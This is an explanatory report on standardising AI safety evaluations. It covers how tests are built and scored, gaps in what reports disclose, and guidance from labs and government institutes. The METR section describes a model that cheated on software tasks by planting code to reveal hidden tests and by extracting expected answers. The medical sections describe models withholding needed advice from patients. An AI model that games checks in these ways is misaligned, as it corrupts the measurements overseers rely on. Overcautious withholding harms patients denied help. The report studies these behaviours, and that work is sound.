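# Standardising AI safety evaluations across labs, regulators and places of use

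## What is an AI safety evaluation, and which parts of it can be made standard?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, run to inform a decision. Most of these tests are of large language models (the programs behind chat assistants) or products built on them. The companies that develop the models (the labs) test them before release, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that also test them. The results already affect decisions. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

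Labs, institutes and regulators would like common standards for these tests so that they can compare and reuse results. It is less clear what a standard would cover, because an evaluation has many parts and people use "standardise" to mean making any one of them uniform.

### The parts of one evaluation

A test of whether a chat model gives dangerous medical advice starts with a decision, such as whether a lab should release the model or a health service should put it on its website. The *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, also puts purpose first, because purpose shapes the choice of test items, the scoring and the report.

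The next part is the risk model, an account of how the measured property could lead to harm. An AI model could recommend the wrong drug, which the patient then takes, or it could leave out advice the patient needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave several models the case of a patient on alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures when someone stops taking it suddenly. The patient has ten days of pills left, a six-week wait for a psychiatrist and a family doctor who will not prescribe more. A reply that says only "see a psychiatrist" contains no false statement but does not reduce the risk of seizures. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in AI advice on real consultation cases, so a risk model that covers only wrong statements would miss most of these errors.

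The construct is the property the tester wants to measure. "Dangerous medical advice" is too vague to be a construct. Wu and colleagues instead measure the potential for severe harm if a physician applied the advice directly, and they count harmful recommendations separately from missing recommendations.

The tester then needs test items. Wu and colleagues took 100 electronic consultations in which a physician had written to a specialist at an academic medical centre. They had physicians alter details to make 1,000 variants, and listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in these cases. Specialists rated each action for how far its benefit outweighs its harm, giving 12,747 ratings in total.

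The next step is to run the model on the items, which involves many choices that look minor: the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the length limit on answers, whether safety filters are on, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory or a sequence of steps. Gringras limited answers to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words). GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the questions worded as a doctor would ask them, but for none of those worded as a patient would, and 85 of its 86 empty answers had hit the limit. The scoring rule gave empty answers the worst mark, so GPT-5.2 appeared to serve patients better than doctors. Excluding the empty answers reversed the difference.

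This stage also includes elicitation, in which the tester adjusts prompts, tools or even training to bring out the most the model can do. Making these adjustments on the same items used for the final score is likely to inflate that score, so the Network advises using separate items for elicitation and scoring.

In scoring, a person or another language model (a "judge") uses a rubric, or written grading scheme, to turn answers into numbers. Wu and colleagues compute precision *P*, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall *R*, the share of necessary actions that appear in the advice. They weight both by severity and combine them as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either is low. If a model recommends the right urine test but omits a necessary antibiotic, its precision is perfect but its F1 is poor because recall is low.

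The report should give the result and its uncertainty, the exact model version and the settings. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (fixed sets of items with fixed scoring rules). Only 16% of these used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A report must also state how widely its claim applies. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain, and two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

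The last part of an evaluation is the threshold, the result at which somebody acts. In Wu and colleagues' study, individual models gave advice with potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37%. To set a threshold among those figures, a hospital must judge how much risk is acceptable, which more measurement will not settle.

### Types of evaluation

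Testers can look for quite different things in the same medical chatbot.

| Type | What the tester wants to find out | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What the model can do when someone gets the best out of it | Can it work out a safe schedule for coming off alprazolam? |
| Propensity test | How likely it is to behave in a certain way | How often does it withhold the schedule from a patient? |
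| Safeguard test | Whether protections hold against someone trying to defeat them | Can a user talk it into naming a lethal dose? |
| Human uplift study | What people achieve with the model, against what they achieve without it | Do patients choose the right course of action more often than with a web search? |
| Audit of practices | Whether the company works as it should | Did the lab run its tests before release and keep the records? |

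In Gringras's alprazolam case, Claude Opus had the capability to answer but not always the propensity. It gave a schedule in all five answers when the question was worded as a psychiatrist's, and in none of the five when it was worded as a patient's. A capability test would have shown that the model could give one. The two versions also differ in tone and clinical detail, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole framing, not just of who is asking. Llama 4 did poorly on both versions, which may simply reflect a lack of capability.

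Uplift studies need human participants and a comparison group. In safety work, they often focus on misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the change in a user's capacity to cause harm when a frontier model assists. An audit does not have to test the model. ISO/IEC 42006, listed in *International Standards on AI* from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets requirements for the bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. A lab could hold such a certificate even if its chatbot gave bad advice.

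Every type of evaluation except the audit also involves a choice between testing the model (the trained network) and testing the system (the model together with its scaffold, filters, data and users). Wu and colleagues tested general-purpose models alongside four clinical products that look up medical sources before they answer, and the clinical products had the lowest error rates. That advantage belongs to the whole system, so a hospital that read only the underlying model's score would learn little about the product, and a lab could not claim the product's score for the model alone.

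### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if new runs or another grader give the same result. It has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers meant to measure, and external validity to the degree that its results hold outside the conditions of the test.

Gringras's work contains a test that has the first quality but, it seems, not the second. Two physicians graded 100 answers with the same rubric as the judge, a language model. The physicians' weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.578 with each other, and 0.571 and 0.745 with the judge. By the usual check, the judge grades as well as a physician. But a second, more structured evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 answers, and the judge had scored 477 of those answers (86.6%) as having none. Gringras attributes these misses to the rubric, which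 limits the harm score of any refusal that points the patient to usable help, so a more careful grader using the same rubric would miss them too.

The second evaluation is not a gold standard either. Claude Opus 4.6 carried it out, although Claude Opus was among the models tested, and a single physician wrote all the scenarios and chose them because they set caution against need. The 86.6% is best read as a disagreement between two instruments meant to measure the same construct. It still shows that graders can agree with one another and miss what they were meant to grade.

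Medicine has guidelines to check against, but the constructs in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) have no established gold-standard measure, so researchers have to look for other signs that a test measures what it is meant to. One sign is whether the answers to different items are related in the way the construct predicts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts that try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model and yield one score. Readers may easily take that score for the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. If a single tendency θ drives the answers, the chance that a model passes an item should follow σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates models, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1.

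They fitted this equation to four fifths of the answers that 81 models gave to 398 items, then predicted the rest. The prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.470, or 0.322 with the most flexible version of a single tendency. It fell to 0.258 with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The single score therefore blends different tendencies, and two models with equal scores may refuse quite different requests. The finding holds for this pool of models, which is small for the method and contains many closely related models.

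External validity can fail even when the construct is sound. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work through the same scenarios, some with one of the models and the rest with whatever they would use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the comparison group did better. Many users left out symptoms, and many dropped a model's correct suggestion. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models are old by now, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones, but a test of medical knowledge still cannot measure how well a model helps a patient.

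### Six things a standard can fix

The mildest kind of standard sets the meaning of terms. For example, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that safety researchers tie "uplift" to risk, while researchers on human performance use it to mean any measurable gain from AI. With a single definition, readers know what a result is about, but local meanings have to give way. If the standard definition of harm leaves out delay, a clinic that counts a delayed referral as harm must justify doing so.

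Benchmarks that use the same word for what they measure may also measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by concept. Rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests. Some of the weak agreement may arise because the benchmarks define the same concept in different but defensible ways, which is a reason to define terms more tightly.

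A standard for process fixes the steps of an evaluation. ISO/IEC 42119-2 (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, has testers start from a system's risks and choose their methods to suit. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a voluntary draft from NIST, covers the steps from setting objectives through running the evaluation to analysing and reporting the results. With fixed steps, a reviewer can see whether a tester skipped one, and the same steps can be used for new models. Testers lose the freedom to take short cuts, which matters most to small teams. Two teams can also follow the same process and still produce numbers that can't be compared.

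Comparing results requires a common protocol, with the same prompts, tools, settings, number of runs and scoring. But a common protocol can make elicitation less effective for some systems. When Wu and colleagues added an example to the prompt to encourage complete advice, general-purpose models improved and the clinical products got worse, so any single prompt would have favoured one group. The Network recommends keeping the scoring constant in every case, but standardising how answers are generated only as far as the evaluation's purpose requires.

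Using fixed items ensures that no model gets easier questions than another, but it also fixes which cases are tested. The NOHARM consultations come from one academic medical centre, and a rural clinic that had to use them could not swap in the complaints it sees most. Labs may also train on published items, knowingly or not. Wu and colleagues hold back a private set for this reason, and a new programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* keeps its test data hidden from the models. However, the clinic cannot check whether hidden cases resemble its patients.

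A common report format probably brings the most benefit for the least sacrifice. Each lab tests as it likes but states the model version, settings and uncertainty in the same places, so readers can see where two tests differ. In return, the lab gives up the choice of which numbers to show. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for such reporting, finds that the literature treats weaknesses in AI evaluation more as failures of disclosure than of practice. Disclosure has limits, though, since a flawless card could have accompanied Gringras's rubric.

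The most demanding standard fixes the threshold. The same result then leads to the same action everywhere, companies know in advance what is expected, and the threshold is harder to change once the scores are known. But a fixed threshold also prevents people from setting their own based on what is available locally without the AI. A clinic whose patients would otherwise wait six weeks for advice might reasonably accept an error rate that a hospital with specialists on call would refuse.

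### Who wants to know what

How much of an evaluation people want standardised depends on what they need to find out. A lab needs to know whether it can release a model and with which safeguards. It benefits from knowing the threshold early. It also has reason to resist a protocol under which its model performs below its best, unless the test is for dangerous capabilities, in which case it has reason to accept one. Government institutes want to know what the most capable models can do and how they compare across labs, which requires common protocols and, for some purposes, common test items.

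A regulator needs to know whether a company has met its obligations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (that the test supports its conclusion under its own conditions), external validity and reproducibility. Meeting these requirements depends on process and records as much as on scores. Third-party evaluators, which neither develop nor deploy the system, must be able to defend a result, often with little money and with tests that other people wrote. A shared process and good documentation help them more than another leaderboard would.

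Deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, ask whether it will do harm in their own setting. The answer may depend on the balance between precision and recall. A clinic where a nurse reads every chatbot answer before the patient does can tolerate some unnecessary suggestions, because the nurse will remove them, but has to worry about omissions the nurse may not notice. If patients act on the answers alone, the unnecessary suggestions become dangerous too, and the clinic needs a different score from the same test.

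## What goes wrong when every lab tests in its own way?

People may need different scores from the same test, but they all need to know how the tester arrived at each score. Labs and evaluators currently choose most of their own conventions. A single choice can move a model across a threshold, yet they often leave it out of the published report.

### How scoring rules decide results

In June, METR (2026), a research institute that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR reports results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model planted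 code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

METR usually counts these attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.

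Each rule has some merit. A model that cheats has not done the task, but counting the attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have managed the task honestly. Dropping the attempts removes the hardest part of the test, even though it looks neutral. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure would put it far above Opus 4.6. A common counting rule would not remove the problem, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

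The scaffold, which many testers call a harness, can affect a score as much as the counting rule does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two sets of scores for OpenAI's newest model. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

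The different reasoning settings behind those two scores explain little of the gap. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum setting, and 35.2% and 96.7% with reasoning turned off.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism for GPT-5.6 Sol about five weeks earlier. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

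OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its products, while ARC Prize argues that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. Both arguments seem right, because the Standard harness comes closer to comparing models and the Provider Adapter measures a system. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but people can easily leave the labels out when they repeat the scores. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

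The same difficulty arises in tests for dangerous capabilities as in METR's time horizon and ARC-AGI-3, which measure general capability rather than safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat. The indicative threshold is 80%, the score experts get when the most common expert answer to each question is taken as theirs. Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold, but it refused many questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knew the answer. When OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, the score rises to 90.00%, above the threshold.

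SecureBio, a non-profit that ran outside tests on Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. If OpenAI's raw score of 63.33% counts every refusal as a wrong answer, SecureBio's rule would raise it to about 86% on the 60 questions (63.33 divided by 73.33, the percentage of questions the model answered). METR and the biology testers therefore have the same three options for runs whose results cannot be taken at face value.

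| What the tester does with the disputed runs | GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating on METR's software tasks | GPT-6 Astra, refusals on OpenAI's biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 11.3 hours | 63.3% (below the threshold) |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | about 86%, by calculation (above) |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | 90.0% (above) |

For a test meant to rule out danger, counting refusals as successes is the safer error, but it makes progress harder to track. Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the jump in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training, not to greater knowledge of biology.

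### What reports leave out

Readers could allow for such differences if reports stated the conventions. *Evaluation Cards* measures how often they do. It gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checks whether each came with the few settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, these are the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which act through tools over many steps, they include the scaffold and the limits on the run.

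Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum length was missing from 95.6%, even though an answer limit was enough to reverse one of Gringras's medical findings. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The developers gave none of the basic settings for these pairs, and the outside parties gave 16.6% of them on average.

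Readers can rarely check one result against another, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of those 94 differences may be noise. The study's collection of results also over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. Safety benchmarks do better in one respect, as the developer was the only source in 0.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

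The researchers built their template from 52 papers, selected from 748 candidates, and from interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. It follows an evaluation through five stages: design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. The finished card shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether the score can be compared with others. It also traces each score to its exact origin. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a smaller version of that benchmark, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. The card flags gaps but doesn't give a grade. Much of it is filled in automatically from existing records, because forms that evaluators must complete by hand have rarely been widely adopted.

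An evaluation card says fairly little about the relationship between the tester and the company. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, designed a template for that purpose. It has three principles that apply throughout: justify the choices, state the assumptions and admit the limitations. It then asks for six kinds of information:

- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background;
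- what they evaluated and for what purpose, and when the result will be out of date;
- how they did it;
- what access, time and computing power they had;
- how they were chosen and who paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can have errors corrected.

To see how current practice compares, they scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports scored highest on what was evaluated (1.25 on average) and how (1.15), and lower on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). Only 3 of the 20 covered how the auditors were selected, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even those mostly described the people who supplied human comparison scores. Seven described the auditors' resources. None described what would make the result obsolete, such as further training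 of the model or a new context of use.

The scores measure disclosure, so a report that had no review would get full marks for review if the lab disclosed and justified this. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, norms and company policies. Eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two for disclosure about access, so labs that omit this information are seldom breaking a rule.

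METR's June report includes such details, which readers could not learn from the time horizon alone. OpenAI gave METR the final model, its raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It also says that readers should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

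A full account of a test for weapons knowledge could help somebody build a weapon, so more disclosure is not always better. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the Network of government institutes, says evaluators should by default disclose the purpose of the test and the context it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and other limits, and any conflicts of interest. The post illustrates uncertainty with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may not be better.

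The post recommends withholding dangerous questions and answers, techniques for defeating safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers might train on. How much to disclose depends on the reader. The public gets a description of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more under controls, and the developer may need to know every vulnerability in order to fix it. A reporting standard that rewarded only complete answers would penalise evaluators for following this advice. The STREAM checklist, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, avoids this by letting an evaluator leave out a sensitive detail if a third party attests to it.

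### Three labs, one risk

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied that checklist to the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full, but no single evaluation came close to that. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

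Google DeepMind's report didn't include human scores, so readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models, but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added results from human experts, the model outperformed them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test.

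The labs also relied on different kinds of evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, found that multiple-choice and other automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported a controlled trial with people. In that trial, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a version of Claude without safeguards.

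The number of attempts behind a score also varied. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored its hacking challenges by whether any of 12 attempts worked, and its multiple-choice biology questions by the consensus of 32 answers. If attempts are independent, a model that has a 10% chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt would score about 72% under the 12-attempt rule (1 − 0.9^12). The rule is reasonable because attackers can usually try again, but the result cannot be compared directly with a score from single attempts.

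Thresholds also differ. The table shows how the three companies classify chemical and biological capability. Google DeepMind's entry is from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and is older than the others.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | CB-1: capabilities relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons | Uplift Level 1, with an alert threshold set below it |
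| Higher level | Critical: help for experts in developing a dangerous new threat, or doing the full engineering cycle without a person | CB-2: capabilities relating to the synthesis of novel weapons | |
| Classification | High, not Critical | CB-1, not CB-2 | Below the alert threshold |

OpenAI ties its levels to test scores. It uses four tests for the High level and bases most of the thresholds on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. Astra passed three of the four after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI had few human scores for the Critical level, so it set those thresholds using internal discussion, simple baselines and advice from outside experts. It calls them preliminary, and Astra reached none of them. OpenAI still makes the final classification by judgement and describes it as precautionary.

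Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and applies its ASL-3 safeguards, which it first switched on for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic later said it had done so as a precaution against helping novices. For CB-2, the company asks whether a model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. It used both automated tests and evaluations run by people to answer this for Claude Mythos 5.1, according to an outside review by MCNAIR. Some developers name tests without saying what score would make them act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for quantitative thresholds for this reason.

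The definitions of High and CB-1 sound alike, and both companies add safeguards when a model reaches their threshold. But a regulator could not tell from the definitions whether a model just over one threshold would also be over the other. To find out, somebody would have to run both companies' tests on the same models.

OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to this in the summer of 2025, though not for biological thresholds. Each ran its internal safety and alignment tests on the other's publicly available models. Both relaxed some external safeguards for the tests and published their findings that August. In OpenAI's tests for false statements, the Claude models declined to answer far more often than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which gave more wrong answers. The ranking again depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises refusals. The exercise subjected each company's models to tests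 that the company had not designed, but it did not produce a common scale because each lab kept its own protocols.

### Duplicated tests and lenient evaluators

Advocates of common standards also point to the cost of testing the same model for several governments. In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, Marta Granados Hernández lists a Japanese-led project in the G7, the EU's AI Act, the American government's evaluations (some of them classified) and new principles from a United Nations panel. She warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests, but she gives no count of repeated tests or estimate of their cost.

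There is better evidence that testing time is scarce. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its agent-based tests of whether people can monitor GPT-6 Astra, and it says limited time constrained its analysis. Evaluators told Staufer and colleagues that commercial pressure to release conflicts with thorough testing. If several institutes spend a short window before release on the same questions, some other risk probably goes untested, which leaves the public as well as the companies worse off.

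A second argument is that letting evaluators set their own conventions encourages leniency. A lab has reason to pick an evaluator whose conventions suit it, and evaluators who want the next contract have reason to oblige. Staufer and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to game audits, citing experience in other industries. Their interviewees add that outside evaluators can access private models only with the labs' permission. This evidence doesn't show how often AI labs have actually chosen lenient evaluators. The public record could hardly show it either, since 17 of the 20 reports gave no information about selection or conflicts. In one case, METR published an unflattering account of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating under a contract that let the lab review the text.

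A lab can also choose the testing conventions that favour it without hiring anyone. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI changed five published figures after launching GPT-6 Astra, and the model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation, that settings and graders often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would help readers whichever explanation is right.

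People who are wary of standardisation reply that different tests catch different faults, and results from the virology test support them. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, in which they must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling and hidden a real gain in a dangerous capability. If a standard had fixed that format in early 2025, every lab would have missed the gain. OpenAI has since adopted SecureBio's format for GPT-6 Astra.

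A shared grader can also give every lab wrong results. While testing Astra on SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark of software vulnerabilities, OpenAI found that the official grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause. OpenAI used a stricter method and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. The new score is probably more accurate, but it cannot be compared with results from the old grader.

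Outside institutes have also found weaknesses that developers missed. According to CEPA, the UK institute found more than a dozen in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before release. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up that institute, doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards.

The value of a second test depends on how it differs from the first. If two institutes put the same virology questions to the same model, they mainly check each other's calculations, which is worth doing once. If they use different tests, they may find weaknesses that one of them would have missed. But when their results disagree, they need each other's settings and scoring rules to tell a real weakness from a difference in method.

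## Which common standards exist, and what do they leave open?

When two institutes get different results, they can compare their methods more easily if both followed the same published guidance. Such guidance now exists, but Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in a law-journal article that policymakers invoke AI evaluations themselves as though they were standards, which implies that experts deliberated and reached a consensus. They add that the companies that make and sell AI play a key role in designing those evaluations.

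Since 2024, government institutes, expert groups and legislators have tried to supply the missing deliberation. Most of what they have produced is voluntary and specifies how testing should be carried out. A binding EU law requires standardised protocols, but experts have not yet agreed what those should be.

### Guidance from government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, wrote *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), which later guidance builds on. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international guidance that followed in July still linked to the draft.

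CAISI's draft AI 800-2 is for technical staff at labs, deployers and third-party evaluators. It covers automated benchmark tests, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. CAISI considers these tests particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but accepts that they cannot meet every objective. It expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test. CAISI also asked commenters which practices in the draft were already best practice and which were only emerging. The draft sets out the order of the work and includes a glossary, but evaluators still choose their own benchmarks.

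A companion report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics and recommends generalised linear mixed models. These estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, as does the equation that Stewart and colleagues fitted to HarmBench. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions, which lets evaluators estimate accuracy beyond the benchmark. NIST applied it to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST offers the method as an additional option, so two evaluators with identical scores can still publish error bars of different widths.

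The other official guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CAISI founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but has since dropped "safety" from its name and focused on the science of measurement.

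The Network's members give different reasons for taking part. CAISI wants to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and says it will keep advocating for US interests in the Network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the Network in 2026, cites building trust in systems that cross borders. No Chinese institute belongs to the Network, so a method its members agree on has no official backing in one of the main countries developing advanced models.

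Members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025 and published the points they agreed on the following February. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it;
- explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
- test either best-case performance or expected real-world use, depending on the purpose;
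- check quality, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did;
- describe each evaluation separately in the report;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and use realistic conditions where the results are supposed to apply to the real world;
- consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from place to place.

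Few evaluators would object to these points, but many don't follow them. Nearly all the results in *Evaluation Cards* lacked the settings needed to rerun the test, so following the second point alone would change most reports.

The members also listed five questions they had not agreed on. By July 2026, individual institutes had published papers on three of them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these papers.

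| Open question in February 2026 | Follow-up by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models? | No follow-up paper |
| What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited? | France's institute advises them to start with the decision the work will inform and which results would change it, and to run light tests before deeper ones |
| What should evaluators share, and what should they withhold? | ISED Canada recommends openness, except about sensitive details |
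| How flexible should report templates be? | No follow-up paper |
| How should evaluators test systems, as opposed to models? | Singapore's institute covers risks, test environments, data, metrics and the mix of human and automated scoring |

Each paper gives the view of the institute that wrote it and does not commit the other members. The lack of agreement on risk models matters most for safety, because a score is weak evidence of danger without an account of how the measured property leads to harm. Some attendees pointed out that not all evaluations are meant to measure risk, as when someone runs a model on a public benchmark.

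Standards for testing AI systems may take longer to agree on than other standards. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system, and from one system to several that interact, adds sources of variance to the final result. A standard for systems would have to control these added sources or require evaluators to report them.

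### The Network's best practice

The Network completed its first full guidance document in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. It is voluntary and addresses third-party evaluators who run existing tests and score them automatically. The Network expects new evaluators to begin with such tests, most of which measure capabilities. It leaves out:

- tests of safeguards, including red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's protections;
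- tests of agents;
- assessments that need a domain expert to judge whether the model works at a professional level;
- propensity tests;
- human uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, a field that is only emerging.

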